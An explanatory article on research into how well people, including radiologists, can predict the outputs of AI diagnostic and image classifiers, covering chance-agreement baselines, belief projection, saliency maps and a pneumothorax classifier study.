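# How well humans predict the outputs of AI diagnostic classifiers

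## What it means to predict a classifier's output

An AI diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a medical image or record and returns a finding, such as "pneumothorax present". Hospitals run these programs on chest X-rays and other scans, and a doctor usually makes the final decision. The doctor has to judge when to overrule the program, which is easier if they can predict its outputs, especially its mistakes. Researchers test this ability by asking people to predict an output before they see it.

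A radiologist examines a breathless patient's chest X-ray for a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Near the top of the right lung, she finds a faint line that could be the lung's edge, and she decides that a small pneumothorax is present. A researcher then asks her what an AI classifier will output for the same image. The classifier may miss such a faint line, so its output could differ from her diagnosis. She could assume that it will agree with her, a habit psychologists call belief projection, or she could use what she knows about the classifier. Researchers have asked real radiologists to predict a pneumothorax classifier's outputs, and interpreting the results requires calculating how often two readers would agree anyway.

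### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an X-ray as a grid of numbers. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that resizes each image to 1,025 by 1,025 pixels and converts the brightness of every pixel to a value between 0 and 1. A neural network, essentially a long chain of multiplications and additions, turns those roughly one million values into a confidence score for each finding. During training, an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the numbers by which the network multiplies until the scores on example images come close to those images' labels. Developers assume that a higher score goes with a higher chance of disease, but a score of 0.2 does not necessarily mean a 20% chance.

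In the last step, the classifier compares the score with a threshold and labels the image positive if the score is higher and negative otherwise. The manufacturer usually chooses the threshold. Rudolph and colleagues ran one network on 15,786 routine chest X-rays. At the manufacturer's pneumothorax threshold of 0.208, the system flagged 10.6% of them, and at a threshold of 0.079 it flagged 30.5%. Lowering a threshold can only add positives, so about 3,100 X-rays changed label while the images and the network stayed the same. A person who predicts labels is therefore predicting both how the network scores an image and where the threshold was set.

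Researchers grade the labels against the ground truth, a reference diagnosis from a better source. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) uses CT as the ground truth for 920 emergency patients in Türkiye who had a CT scan within four hours of their X-ray. The hospital's commercial classifier scores each finding from 1 to 100 and labels anything above 50 as positive. CT showed a pneumothorax in 65 patients. The classifier flagged 59 of them (true positives) and missed 6 (false negatives). Of the 855 patients without one, it correctly labeled 853 as negative (true negatives) and wrongly labeled 2 as positive (false positives). Its accuracy, the share of all labels that were correct, was 99.1%.

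### Forward simulation

Predicting a model's output is called forward simulation. In the standard definition, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), a person receives an input and an explanation of the model and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Many later experiments show the explanation only at an earlier stage, or not at all. If a classifier misses a faint pneumothorax, a radiologist who predicted the miss is marked correct, and one who predicted "pneumothorax present" is marked wrong, even though the patient has a pneumothorax. Forward simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which a person's prediction matches the classifier's output.

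*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual experiment into an initial phase, a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Participants are first told what the task is, then study example inputs with the model's outputs and sometimes explanations, and finally predict the outputs for new inputs without being shown the answers. They usually see few examples. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which used classifiers of film reviews and personal incomes, gave people 16 examples and then 16 or 32 test items, and did not let them look back at the examples. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 training trials, each followed by the AI's actual answer, and 20 test trials without it.

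In the learning phase, participants are supposed to build a mental model, meaning their working beliefs about what a system does, what it relies on and where it fails. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who studied language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, define the term more narrowly, as a mapping from each new input to the output the person expects, or to a blank if the person cannot tell. A radiologist's mental model might include the belief that a classifier mistakes chest drains for pneumothoraces. The developers of the system in Rudolph and colleagues' study added training images to reduce this bias.

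Explanations are meant to improve the mental model. The most common kind for images is the saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested six ways of making these maps on 1,150 online participants. In one experiment, the classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. After studying 15 example images with its outputs, participants correctly predicted 62.9% of its labels on new images. Participants who also saw the most useful kind of map beside the examples predicted 84.1%. In another experiment, on pictures of two fox species that the classifier often confused, none of the maps helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not what it detected in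 them, which is of little use when the two animals look alike there.

These participants never saw a map during the test, because a map can reveal the classifier's output. If a map turned red for every positive label and blue for every negative one, anybody could predict the labels perfectly from the colours and learn nothing about the classifier. When an explanation reveals the output in this way, it is called prediction leakage. Hase and Bansal count three earlier experiments that tested participants on the same items they explained. Researchers usually avoid leakage by explaining some cases and testing on others. Baer and colleagues kept an overlay on screen during the test, but it marked only where the decisive feature lay in a curve, so participants still had to work out the label from the curve.

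Language models now often replace people in these experiments, as in Poché and colleagues' work, because human participants are expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these language models can predict a classifier's output without using the explanations, so a language model's high score is weak evidence that a person could have used them.

### Predicting, judging and explaining

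Predicting a classifier's output is easy to confuse with judging whether that output is correct, or with diagnosing the patient. Suppose a radiologist sees the AI's label, "no pneumothorax", next to an X-ray. She could judge the label wrong by reading the X-ray alone, without knowing how the classifier works or how often it fails. A colleague who knows that the classifier misses faint lines might correctly predict its negative label and still be unsure whether the patient has a pneumothorax.

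In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested predicting a system's output separately from checking it. Participants read the written rules of a system that recommended medicines for imaginary aliens, so they had no prior knowledge to draw on. In simulation questions they worked out the recommendation themselves, and in verification questions they checked one already on the screen. They could check it only against the rules, whereas a doctor checks an AI's diagnosis against the patient and so can judge it correctly without any mental model of the AI.

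Predicting a classifier's outputs is also different from stating its rule. A radiologist might notice that the classifier flags most X-rays from one ward and predict its outputs there fairly well, even though the score depends on the chest drains that many patients on that ward have. If a patient with a drain moved to another ward, her prediction would fail. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues more generally that being able to replicate a process does not imply understanding it, and compares this to the difference between procedural and declarative knowledge, roughly knowing how and knowing that. Baer and colleagues therefore asked their participants for the rule in a separate question after the prediction test.

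### How often two readers agree anyway

A forward simulation score means little unless we know what a person would score with no knowledge of the AI. The natural baseline is the score of someone who always predicts that the AI will share their own diagnosis.

Let *h* be the person's diagnostic accuracy and *a* the AI's, for a finding that is either present or absent. The prediction matches the AI's label in two situations. Either both are right, or both are wrong, since with only two possible labels two wrong answers must be the same answer. If the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on a case that the person gets wrong than on any other, the probabilities multiply:

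match rate = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

For a radiologist with *h* = 0.85 and an AI with *a* = 0.90, both are right on 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of cases and both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so they agree on 78% of cases. She would therefore predict 78% of the AI's labels correctly by giving her own diagnosis, without having learned anything about the classifier.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same expression for the agreement expected by chance between any two observers, human or machine. It then measures agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed rate minus the expected rate, divided by one minus the expected rate. If the radiologist and the AI agreed on 83% of cases, kappa would be 0.05 / 0.22, or about 0.23, a sign that they tend to fail on the same images. Her score from always predicting agreement would also rise to 83%, again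 with no insight into the AI. Agreement could be as high as 95% if she erred on every case that the AI got wrong, and as low as 75% if the two never erred together.

In practice, human and AI errors are sometimes close to independent. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image classifiers and found kappa near zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. That study used everyday objects and older networks, but some medical results are similar. Damar and Yaman also had an emergency physician read the 920 X-rays without seeing the AI's output. Of 98 nodules or masses, the AI missed 36 and the physician missed 66. Both missed 22, close to the 24 expected if their errors were independent. In a small mammography study, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications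 on Screening Mammograms* (2026), the AI did poorly on seven of 30 cases and most readers failed on six. One case was in both groups, compared with 1.4 expected by chance.

Radiologists and classifiers probably still share errors on some findings, because some images are hard for both. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) reports that one system flagged 97.4% of pneumothoraces wider than 35 millimetres but 44.9% of smaller ones. If radiologists also tend to miss the small ones, misses will coincide more often than the formula predicts. The baseline therefore has to come from the experiment's own readers and images.

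### Why the AI's wrong outputs need their own score

Many researchers build test sets on which the AI is wrong half the time. Colin and colleagues did so for the wolves and the foxes, and Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. With *a* = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*), which is 0.5 for every value of *h*. A diagnostician who always predicts that the AI will agree with them therefore predicts half the labels correctly, however skilled they are.

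On a test set balanced between the AI's correct and wrong labels, a person can score somewhat above 50% without a mental model of the AI, because people and the AI make some of the same errors. Suppose a radiologist correctly diagnoses 90% of the cases that the AI gets right but only 70% of those it gets wrong, because the latter are harder. If she always predicts that the AI will agree with her, she matches 90% of its correct labels and 30% of its wrong ones, an average of 60%. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 69.7% in forward tests before they saw any explanation. Some of the margin over 50% probably comes from learning from the 16 examples, and some may come from items that mislead both people and networks.

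Ordinary cases are a much worse test. If an AI is 90% accurate, a person who always predicts the true diagnosis will predict the AI's output correctly 90% of the time but miss every error. The table compares this person with the radiologist from the worked example and a hypothetical third person who has some idea of when the AI fails.

| How the person predicts | Match when AI is correct | Match when AI is wrong | Overall, AI 90% accurate | Overall, AI 50% accurate |
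|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis every time | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Own diagnosis every time (85% accurate, independent errors) | 85% | 15% | 78% | 50% |
| Some knowledge of the AI's failures | 88% | 60% | 85% | 74% |

On ordinary cases, a person who knows nothing about the AI's failures predicts its output more accurately than one who can foresee most of them. When a finding is rare, a person can predict most of the labels without even looking at the images. In Damar and Yaman's cohort, the classifier labeled 859 of 920 patients negative for pneumothorax, so answering "negative" every time would have predicted 93.4% of its labels.

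In the same cohort, the classifier missed six pneumothoraces, five of which the physician had caught. If the physician had always predicted that the classifier would agree with their own reading, they would have failed to predict those five misses. The overall figure doesn't show this, even though a missed pneumothorax is the output a doctor most needs to anticipate.

Studies therefore need to report forward simulation accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. To measure accuracy on the wrong cases, they have to select cases deliberately. That classifier gave eight wrong pneumothorax labels in 920, so a random test of 20 X-rays would include at least one of those errors only about one time in six.

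## People expect an image classifier to agree with them

People who know nothing about a classifier usually guess that it will give the same answer they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, using everyday photographs, which most people can label without training. The researchers adapted ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, to classify images into 100 categories such as barns, flagpoles and electric fans. The test included categories that the network labels reliably and others that it often confuses.

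The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of 631. Each participant saw 150 photographs, each with two possible labels, and guessed which label "the robot" would choose. The researchers warned them that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but gave no feedback on their guesses. The network had labeled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 wrongly. For each error, the two options were the true label and the network's label.

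In the simplest of the 15 conditions, participants saw only the photograph and the names of the two categories. In others, they also saw four example images (two from each category), saliency maps over every image on the screen, or both. Some groups saw helpful examples, which should lead a viewer towards the network's answer, and others saw a mixture of helpful and misleading examples, which the researchers call random. In some conditions, "Category A" and "Category B" replaced the category names.

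### Predictions without an explanation

The 76 participants in the simplest condition predicted 85.3% of the network's correct labels and 32.5% of its wrong ones. Overall they predicted 49.8%, no better than a coin toss, which would have scored about 50% on both kinds of label. A person who knew every true label and always expected the network to agree would have scored 100% on the correct labels and 0% on the wrong ones, or 33% overall, because the network mislabeled two-thirds of the photographs. The participants' scores fall between these two patterns, somewhat nearer to the second.

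Yang, Vong and colleagues also measured how familiar the categories were by having seven other people rate whether they could tell each pair apart. On familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the network's correct labels and worse at predicting its errors. This is further evidence of projection. Someone who can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier will expect the robot to manage it too, while someone who can't will more readily believe it made a mistake.

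However, the researchers never asked participants for their own labels. They used the true label instead, reasoning that people are good at naming such photographs. Participants probably mislabeled some of the harder ones, and if the network had made the same mistake, participants who expected it to agree with them would have predicted its output correctly. Projection may therefore have been stronger than the 32.5% suggests.

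A participant who simply believed that the robot was very accurate would have made the same predictions. They would choose the label they thought was true, without assuming that the robot sees pictures as they do. To separate the two beliefs, researchers need a task with no correct answer.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice of a chatbot acting for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. People gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. Participants who gave more also expected the AI to give more, with predictions rising by about a third of a token for each extra token they gave.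 All nine problems showed a similar positive relationship. It also appeared in a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict the choices of humans rather than an AI. Averaged over the nine problems, people projected onto the AI 0.87 times as strongly as onto other people. Giving away tokens is very different from labeling photographs, but people's own answers evidently affect their predictions even when the AI's accuracy can't be the reason.

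People also expect an AI to find the same things difficult as they do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) asked 911 participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular school mathematics problems. For every 10-point rise in the share of humans who failed a problem, participants' estimate of ChatGPT's chances fell by 3.2 points. A separate group who predicted the success of a randomly chosen person lowered their estimates by 6.5 points. Participants seem to have only partly understood that an AI is different from a person, since the success of the version tested (GPT-3.5) was unrelated to human difficulty. A radiologist with the same habit would expect a classifier to catch obvious findings and miss faint ones.

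This expectation may also affect how people judge errors they have already seen. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to highlight everyone near a railway track. Their ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed people who were barely visible, and by about 12 more when it missed people whom a human would easily spot. Projection could explain the extra 12 points, but so could the greater danger of missing people who are easy to see, since they are usually closer to the train.

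### What examples and saliency maps changed

In the 2021 experiment, the 66 participants who saw named categories, helpful examples and saliency maps predicted 55.0% of the network's labels, about five points more than those who saw no explanation. They predicted more of its errors (44.0% versus 32.5%) but fewer of its correct labels (78.9% versus 85.3%).

Much of this gain depends on the mix of photographs. With explanations, participants expected the true label less often whether the network was right or wrong, which raised their scores because the network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. Someone who always expected it to be wrong would have scored 67%. If the network had been right on 90% of the photographs and the same rates had held, participants would have scored 80% without explanations and 75% with them. Participants did become slightly better at telling when the network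 was right. Without explanations, they expected the true label 18 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and with explanations, 23 points more often. Most of the rest of the gain came from expecting the network to be wrong more often in general.

Yang, Vong and colleagues also estimated the effects of maps and examples separately, using all 15 conditions. The table shows the factor by which each multiplied the odds of a correct prediction.

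| Explanation | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, compared with no maps | 0.57 | 1.54 |
| Examples of either kind, compared with none | No significant change | No significant change |
| Helpful examples, compared with random ones | 2.16 | No significant change |

Saliency maps helped people predict the network's errors but made their predictions somewhat less accurate when the network was right. The network labeled one photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, so anyone who knows what a barn looks like could see that something was wrong. The maps weakened the effect of familiarity by making participants more willing to expect errors on photographs they found easy. Helpful examples improved predictions most when the categories were unfamiliar and the network was right, perhaps because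 participants first had to learn what distinguished the two categories.

The maps also revealed some of the answer. The researchers computed each photograph's map for the label the network had chosen, and left it on the screen while participants made their prediction. A bright patch over a weathervane, for example, nearly gives away the label "flagpole". The improvement is therefore weak evidence that people could predict the label for a new photograph without a map.

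### How people interpret an explanation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for these predictions. According to their theory, people start by expecting the AI to give their own answer. They then compare its saliency map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift towards the label whose map fits better. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

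P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = p(*e* | *c*, *x*) P(*c* | *x*) / Σ p(*e* | *c′*, *x*) P(*c′* | *x*)

Here *x* is the image, *c* is a label and *e* is the saliency map on the screen. P(*c* | *x*) is the prior, the probability that a person gives to the AI choosing *c* before they see the map. The likelihood, p(*e* | *c*, *x*), stands for how probable it is that the person would have drawn this map to justify *c*. The sum in the denominator runs over every available label *c′*, so that the final probabilities add up to 1. P(*c* | *e*, *x*) is the person's prediction after seeing the map. The likelihood has its own formula:

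p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp[−λ(1 − *s*)]

The similarity *s* between the AI's map and the person's own is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers calculate it by multiplying the maps pixel by pixel, adding up the products and dividing the total by the product of the two maps' lengths, where a map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The constant λ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps diverge, and is the only number they fitted to participants' answers. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less from one thing to another the less alike the two are.

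Suppose that the barn photograph has only three patches: the pole of the weathervane, the roof and the wall. Before seeing a map, a person gives "barn" a probability of 0.8 and "flagpole" 0.2. The AI's map has values of 0.8 on the pole, 0.6 on the roof and 0 on the wall. To justify "flagpole", the person would mark only the pole, with a value of 1, so *s* = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. To justify "barn", they would give the roof 0.6 and the wall 0.8, so *s* = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. (All three maps have length 1, so the division changes nothing.)

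With λ = 5, the exponential term is exp(−5 × 0.2) = 0.37 for "flagpole" and exp(−5 × 0.64) = 0.041 for "barn". The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels, so it cancels. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.074 for "flagpole" and 0.8 × 0.041 = 0.033 for "barn". The person's probability for "flagpole" rises from 20% to 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.033), or about 69%.

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had labeled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. One group of 41 people predicted the network's labels without maps, and their answers supplied the prior. They expected the true label 73% of the time. Another 46 people did so with maps, and two other groups drew the regions they thought mattered for each label. Maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered them by about 3 when it was right.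 On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted less accurately with a map.

The theory matched these results well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the photographs between the accuracy it predicted and the accuracy people achieved, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that correlation must come from the prior, because a photograph that misled the first group would often mislead the second. The researchers therefore compared the full formula with a version that used only the prior. On photographs left out of the fitting, the full formula's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024), so the map term improves the predictions. The claim that people start from their own answer has less support here, because the prior came from the labels people expected the AI to give, and nobody asked them for their own.

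The formula may also explain why maps didn't help with the two fox species that Colin and colleagues tested. If a person would mark the same part of the animal to justify either label, the two likelihoods are equal and the map doesn't change the prediction. Many medical findings could have this problem. For example, a radiologist might mark the top of the lung to justify either "pneumothorax present" or "no pneumothorax".

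### Showing people a classifier's nearest neighbours

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked participants for their own labels. Their classifier labelled pictures as being about baseball or not. A neural network turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, called features, and a second program used those features to assign the label. Pictures with similar features are neighbours, even if a person sees little resemblance between them. To find a picture's neighbours, the researchers compressed the features into a two-dimensional map and took the four closest pictures on it. They deliberately chose many test pictures whose neighbours belonged to the other category.

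The 149 participants worked through three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's and then learned its actual answer. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block. One group saw only the test pictures, while the other also saw the four neighbours in the second and third blocks.

In the last block, participants who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 labels on average, against 12.8 for the others. The 1.5-label difference is statistically clear, but someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. The scores also combine predictions of the classifier's correct and wrong labels, so they don't show how much of the gain came from foreseeing errors.

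Participants who saw no neighbours averaged 12.8. They labeled about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves, so they would have scored nearly 14 by always predicting that the classifier would agree with them. They must have expected it to differ from them on some pictures, and mostly chose the wrong ones. Someone who predicted an error on three randomly chosen pictures in every 20 would also average 12.8. Forty rounds of feedback had apparently taught the participants that the classifier made mistakes, but not which pictures it got wrong. One participant wrote that the only thing that changed during the experiment was their confusion.

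Participants who saw four neighbours predicted the classifier's choice better when more of those neighbours belonged to the category it had chosen. They may simply have counted the neighbours in each category, which would improve their predictions without giving them much idea of what the classifier had detected.

The neighbours also made participants' own labels less accurate. In the first block, before any neighbours appeared, the group that would later see them labeled 98.9% of the pictures correctly. In the next two blocks this fell to 92.4% and 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, only 56% of those who saw it with neighbours were right, compared with 99% of those who saw it alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures more as the classifier did, which they call "mechanomorphizing". Some participants may instead have answered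 carelessly because the screen was more crowded. A hospital that used neighbours to help doctors predict an AI would need to check that the doctors' own diagnoses didn't get worse.

### From photographs to diagnosis

People are nearly always right about everyday photographs, so projecting their own answer onto the classifier fails mainly when the classifier is wrong. But doctors make mistakes too, and a doctor who projects will also mispredict the AI when it is right and the doctor is wrong. The doctor may then be surprised by an output that should have corrected the mistake.

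Expecting the AI to agree is still a sensible default when the doctor knows nothing about it and both are usually right. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, radiologists and an AI gave the same stage to 35 of 46 rectal cancers, so a radiologist who expected agreement would have predicted the AI's stage 76% of the time. But that radiologist would have foreseen only two of the AI's nine errors, because only two of the 35 shared answers were wrong. Seven of the radiologists' eight errors overstated how advanced the tumour was, probably out of caution, whereas five of the AI's errors understated it and four overstated it. Radiologists who expected the AI to be as cautious as they were would not have anticipated the understaging.

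For some findings, expecting the classifier to agree is less accurate than guessing. In Damar and Yaman's study, the physician and the classifier agreed on only 40 of the 98 nodules and masses, so a physician who always expected agreement would have been right 41% of the time.

Agreement also varies from one reader to another. *Robust performance of deep learning for distinguishing glioblastoma from single brain metastasis* (2020) compared two human readers with four classifiers on brain tumours. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.51 between the two humans, 0.61 to 0.74 among the classifiers, and 0.17 to 0.55 between a human and a classifier. At the top of that last range, a reader could use their own diagnosis to predict a classifier's about as well as a colleague's, but at the bottom it predicted the classifier's poorly.

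Looking harder at the image may not help people predict a classifier's output, because classifiers can use details that doctors ignore. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* reports that neural networks looking for soft-tissue lesions in breast images relied on fine detail that radiologists did not use, outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. The comparison was inconclusive for microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits in the breast. A saliency map that highlighted areas only the networks used might look unlike anything a radiologist would draw for either label. If so, Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory implies that the map would barely change the radiologist's prediction.

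Specialist knowledge could make people more likely to expect a classifier to agree with them. Participants in the 2021 experiment were worst at predicting errors on the categories that people found easiest, and radiologists find many X-rays easy that laypeople would find hard. The more obvious a pneumothorax looks to a radiologist, the harder it may be for her to imagine a classifier missing it.

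Knowing how classifiers fail should make people less likely to expect a classifier to agree with them. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said that users of chest X-ray AI need to be able to judge whether an output is plausible and recognise artefacts and common pitfalls. A radiologist who knows that chest drains mislead a classifier has a reason to expect a false positive on an X-ray she finds easy to read. However, the interviews were mainly about checking outputs, and to predict the error she would have to think of the drain before seeing the AI's answer.

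How a hospital presents the AI might also matter. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI to one group with a name and a humanlike manner, and to another group as a plain "black box". After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of the first group chose the AI for every task, including easy ones at which humans did better, compared with 15% of the second. People may project less onto a diagnostic classifier that displays only a finding and a score than onto a chatbot.

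General experience with AI is probably not enough. He et al. found no evidence that frequent users of AI projected much less or predicted it more accurately. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gives some reason to think otherwise. Overall, errors on easy tasks did not put people off an AI tool significantly more than errors on hard ones. But the difference was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, so those who follow the subject may already expect AI to make errors that people wouldn't. A radiologist with that expectation still wouldn't know which X-rays a particular classifier will get wrong.

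## Radiologists predicting a pneumothorax classifier

Researchers seem to have tested only once whether radiologists can predict an imaging classifier's outputs. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues asked seven radiology residents and a medical student what an AI would output for eight chest X-rays. On average, they predicted six of the eight correctly. But before each prediction, they saw explanations that contained most of the answer.

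The AI's task was to detect a pneumothorax, which makes the lung collapse and can result from injury or lung disease, or occur for no obvious reason. It can be life-threatening and is sometimes very difficult to confirm on an X-ray, according to daisylabs' *SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax Segmentation*, a page about an open contest to build software that detects it. SIIM, an imaging society that helped organise the contest, counted 1,475 teams. Folke and colleagues took their AI, a neural network named AlbuNet, from the winner's published code.

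### How AlbuNet turns pixels into a label

Many classifiers compute a single score for the whole image, but AlbuNet first estimates the probability that each pixel lies inside a pneumothorax. It learned to do this from X-rays on which radiologists had marked the affected regions. The original program then counted the pixels whose probability exceeded one threshold, and labeled the X-ray positive if the count exceeded a second threshold. If the thresholds were 0.5 and 1,000 pixels, for example, an X-ray with 600 pixels above 0.5 would get a negative label, even if those pixels marked a real pneumothorax.

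Folke and colleagues replaced these sharp cut-offs with gradual ones, because their method of choosing examples needs a probability for each label. The new version was right on 90% of X-rays, compared with 86% for the original. It gives each pixel a value *p*:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*q* − *b*₁) × σ(*w*₂*r* − *b*₂)

Here *q* is AlbuNet's probability for the pixel. The quantity *r* ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the image's pixels have a probability above 0.05 and when this pixel ranks high among them. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the numbers *w*₁, *b*₁, *w*₂ and *b*₂ determine where each curve rises and how steeply. The probability that the whole X-ray shows a pneumothorax is the largest *p* of any pixel above 0.05.

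The pixel with the highest *q* also has the highest *r*, so it has the largest *p* if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are positive. The label therefore depends on two features of AlbuNet's probability map, its peak value and the share of pixels above 0.05. With made-up values of *w*₁ = 20, *b*₁ = 10, *w*₂ = 1,000 and *b*₂ = 10, an X-ray with a peak of 0.9 and 3% of its pixels above 0.05 gets a probability of almost 1. If the peak is 0.6 and the share is 0.8%, the two curves give 0.88 and 0.12. Their product is about 0.1, so the label is negative.

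### Choosing examples with Bayesian Teaching

Bayesian Teaching is a method for choosing a few training examples from which a learner will infer what the AI has inferred. It comes from cognitive science, where researchers proposed it to explain why people learn so quickly and reliably from one another. Yang, Vong and colleagues had already used it to select the helpful examples in their experiment with everyday photographs. The general equation is:

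P_T(*D* | Θ) = P_L(Θ | *D*) P_T(*D*) / Σ P_L(Θ | *D′*) P_T(*D′*)

Θ is the conclusion the teacher wants the learner to reach. In this study, it is AlbuNet's label for one X-ray, the target. *D* is a set of training examples. P_L(Θ | *D*) is the probability that a learner who has seen only those examples will reach the conclusion, and P_T(*D*) is the teacher's preference for that set before considering the conclusion. The sum runs over every set *D′* the teacher could have chosen. The result, P_T(*D* | Θ), is the probability that the teacher shows *D*.

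Folke and colleagues allowed only sets containing one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and one false negative. They gave all such sets equal preference, so P_T(*D*) cancels and the teacher's choice depends only on the learner's probability of reaching AlbuNet's label. If that probability were 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 for three possible sets, the teacher would choose them with probabilities of about 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01.

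The learner in these calculations was a program that had AlbuNet's pixel probabilities from the start and only had to work out *w*₁, *b*₁, *w*₂ and *b*₂ from the four examples. For each target X-ray, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of four examples, fitted the learner to each set and computed its probability of a pneumothorax in the target. They kept the sets that brought this probability within a millionth of 1 if AlbuNet had labeled the target positive, or within a millionth of 0 if AlbuNet had labeled it negative. They picked one of the sets they kept at random to show to participants.

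This procedure does not use the target's true diagnosis. If AlbuNet missed a pneumothorax, the method searched for four examples that would lead the learner to miss it too. For instance, AlbuNet might miss a pneumothorax because only a small area of its probability map is bright. A suitable set could include another missed pneumothorax with a slightly larger bright area, from which the learner would infer that areas of this size don't count as a pneumothorax.

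### The prediction task

Six of the residents worked at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London and one at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They had one to ten years' experience, with an average of three. All eight participants did the experiment online on their own computers.

For each X-ray, a participant first gave their own diagnosis on a scale from 0 (certain there is no pneumothorax) to 100 (certain there is one). They then went through the four examples one at a time, each with its true diagnosis, AlbuNet's label and probability, and a saliency map. Next they saw the target X-ray again with AlbuNet's saliency map for it. Finally, they predicted AlbuNet's diagnosis on a similar scale. The screen showed their own diagnosis, and they could reopen the examples. They had no time limit, and after each prediction they learned whether it was right.

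The eight X-rays were two true positives, two true negatives, two false positives and two false negatives. AlbuNet was wrong on half of them, so a participant who always expected it to agree with them would usually score about 50%. General suspicion of the AI wouldn't have raised the score either, though it did in the photograph experiment, where two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

Participants scored between five and seven out of eight, with an average of six. That is about 48 correct predictions out of 64, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84% if the predictions were independent. The interval is probably too narrow, because all eight participants seem to have judged the same eight X-rays, so one unusually easy image would have raised everyone's score. Still, they were almost certainly not guessing, because eight people tossing coins would all get at least five right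 only about three times in 10,000. A single person would get six or more right that way about 14% of the time.

Folke and colleagues report a single score for all eight X-rays, so it is unclear how well participants predicted AlbuNet's errors. An average of six could mean that they predicted all four of its correct labels and two of its four errors, or three of each.

### Allowing for the participants' own diagnoses

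In principle, participants could have scored 75% just by expecting AlbuNet to agree with them. That would require their diagnostic accuracy to be 50 percentage points higher on the X-rays AlbuNet got right than on those it got wrong, say 90% and 40%. That is a wide gap, but these X-rays were evidently difficult, since participants' ratings averaged only 21 points higher when a pneumothorax was present than when it was absent (95% credible interval 8 to 34).

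The researchers therefore compared statistical models of the participants' predictions. The simplest used only each participant's own diagnosis and their general tendency to give high or low ratings. A second model also included AlbuNet's actual label, and it was clearly better at predicting trials left out of the fitting (its score was higher by 11.8, with a standard error of 3.5). This suggests that participants had picked up something about AlbuNet's output that their own diagnosis did not contain. When a participant gave two X-rays the same diagnosis but AlbuNet labeled them differently, the participant's predictions tended to differ in the right direction.

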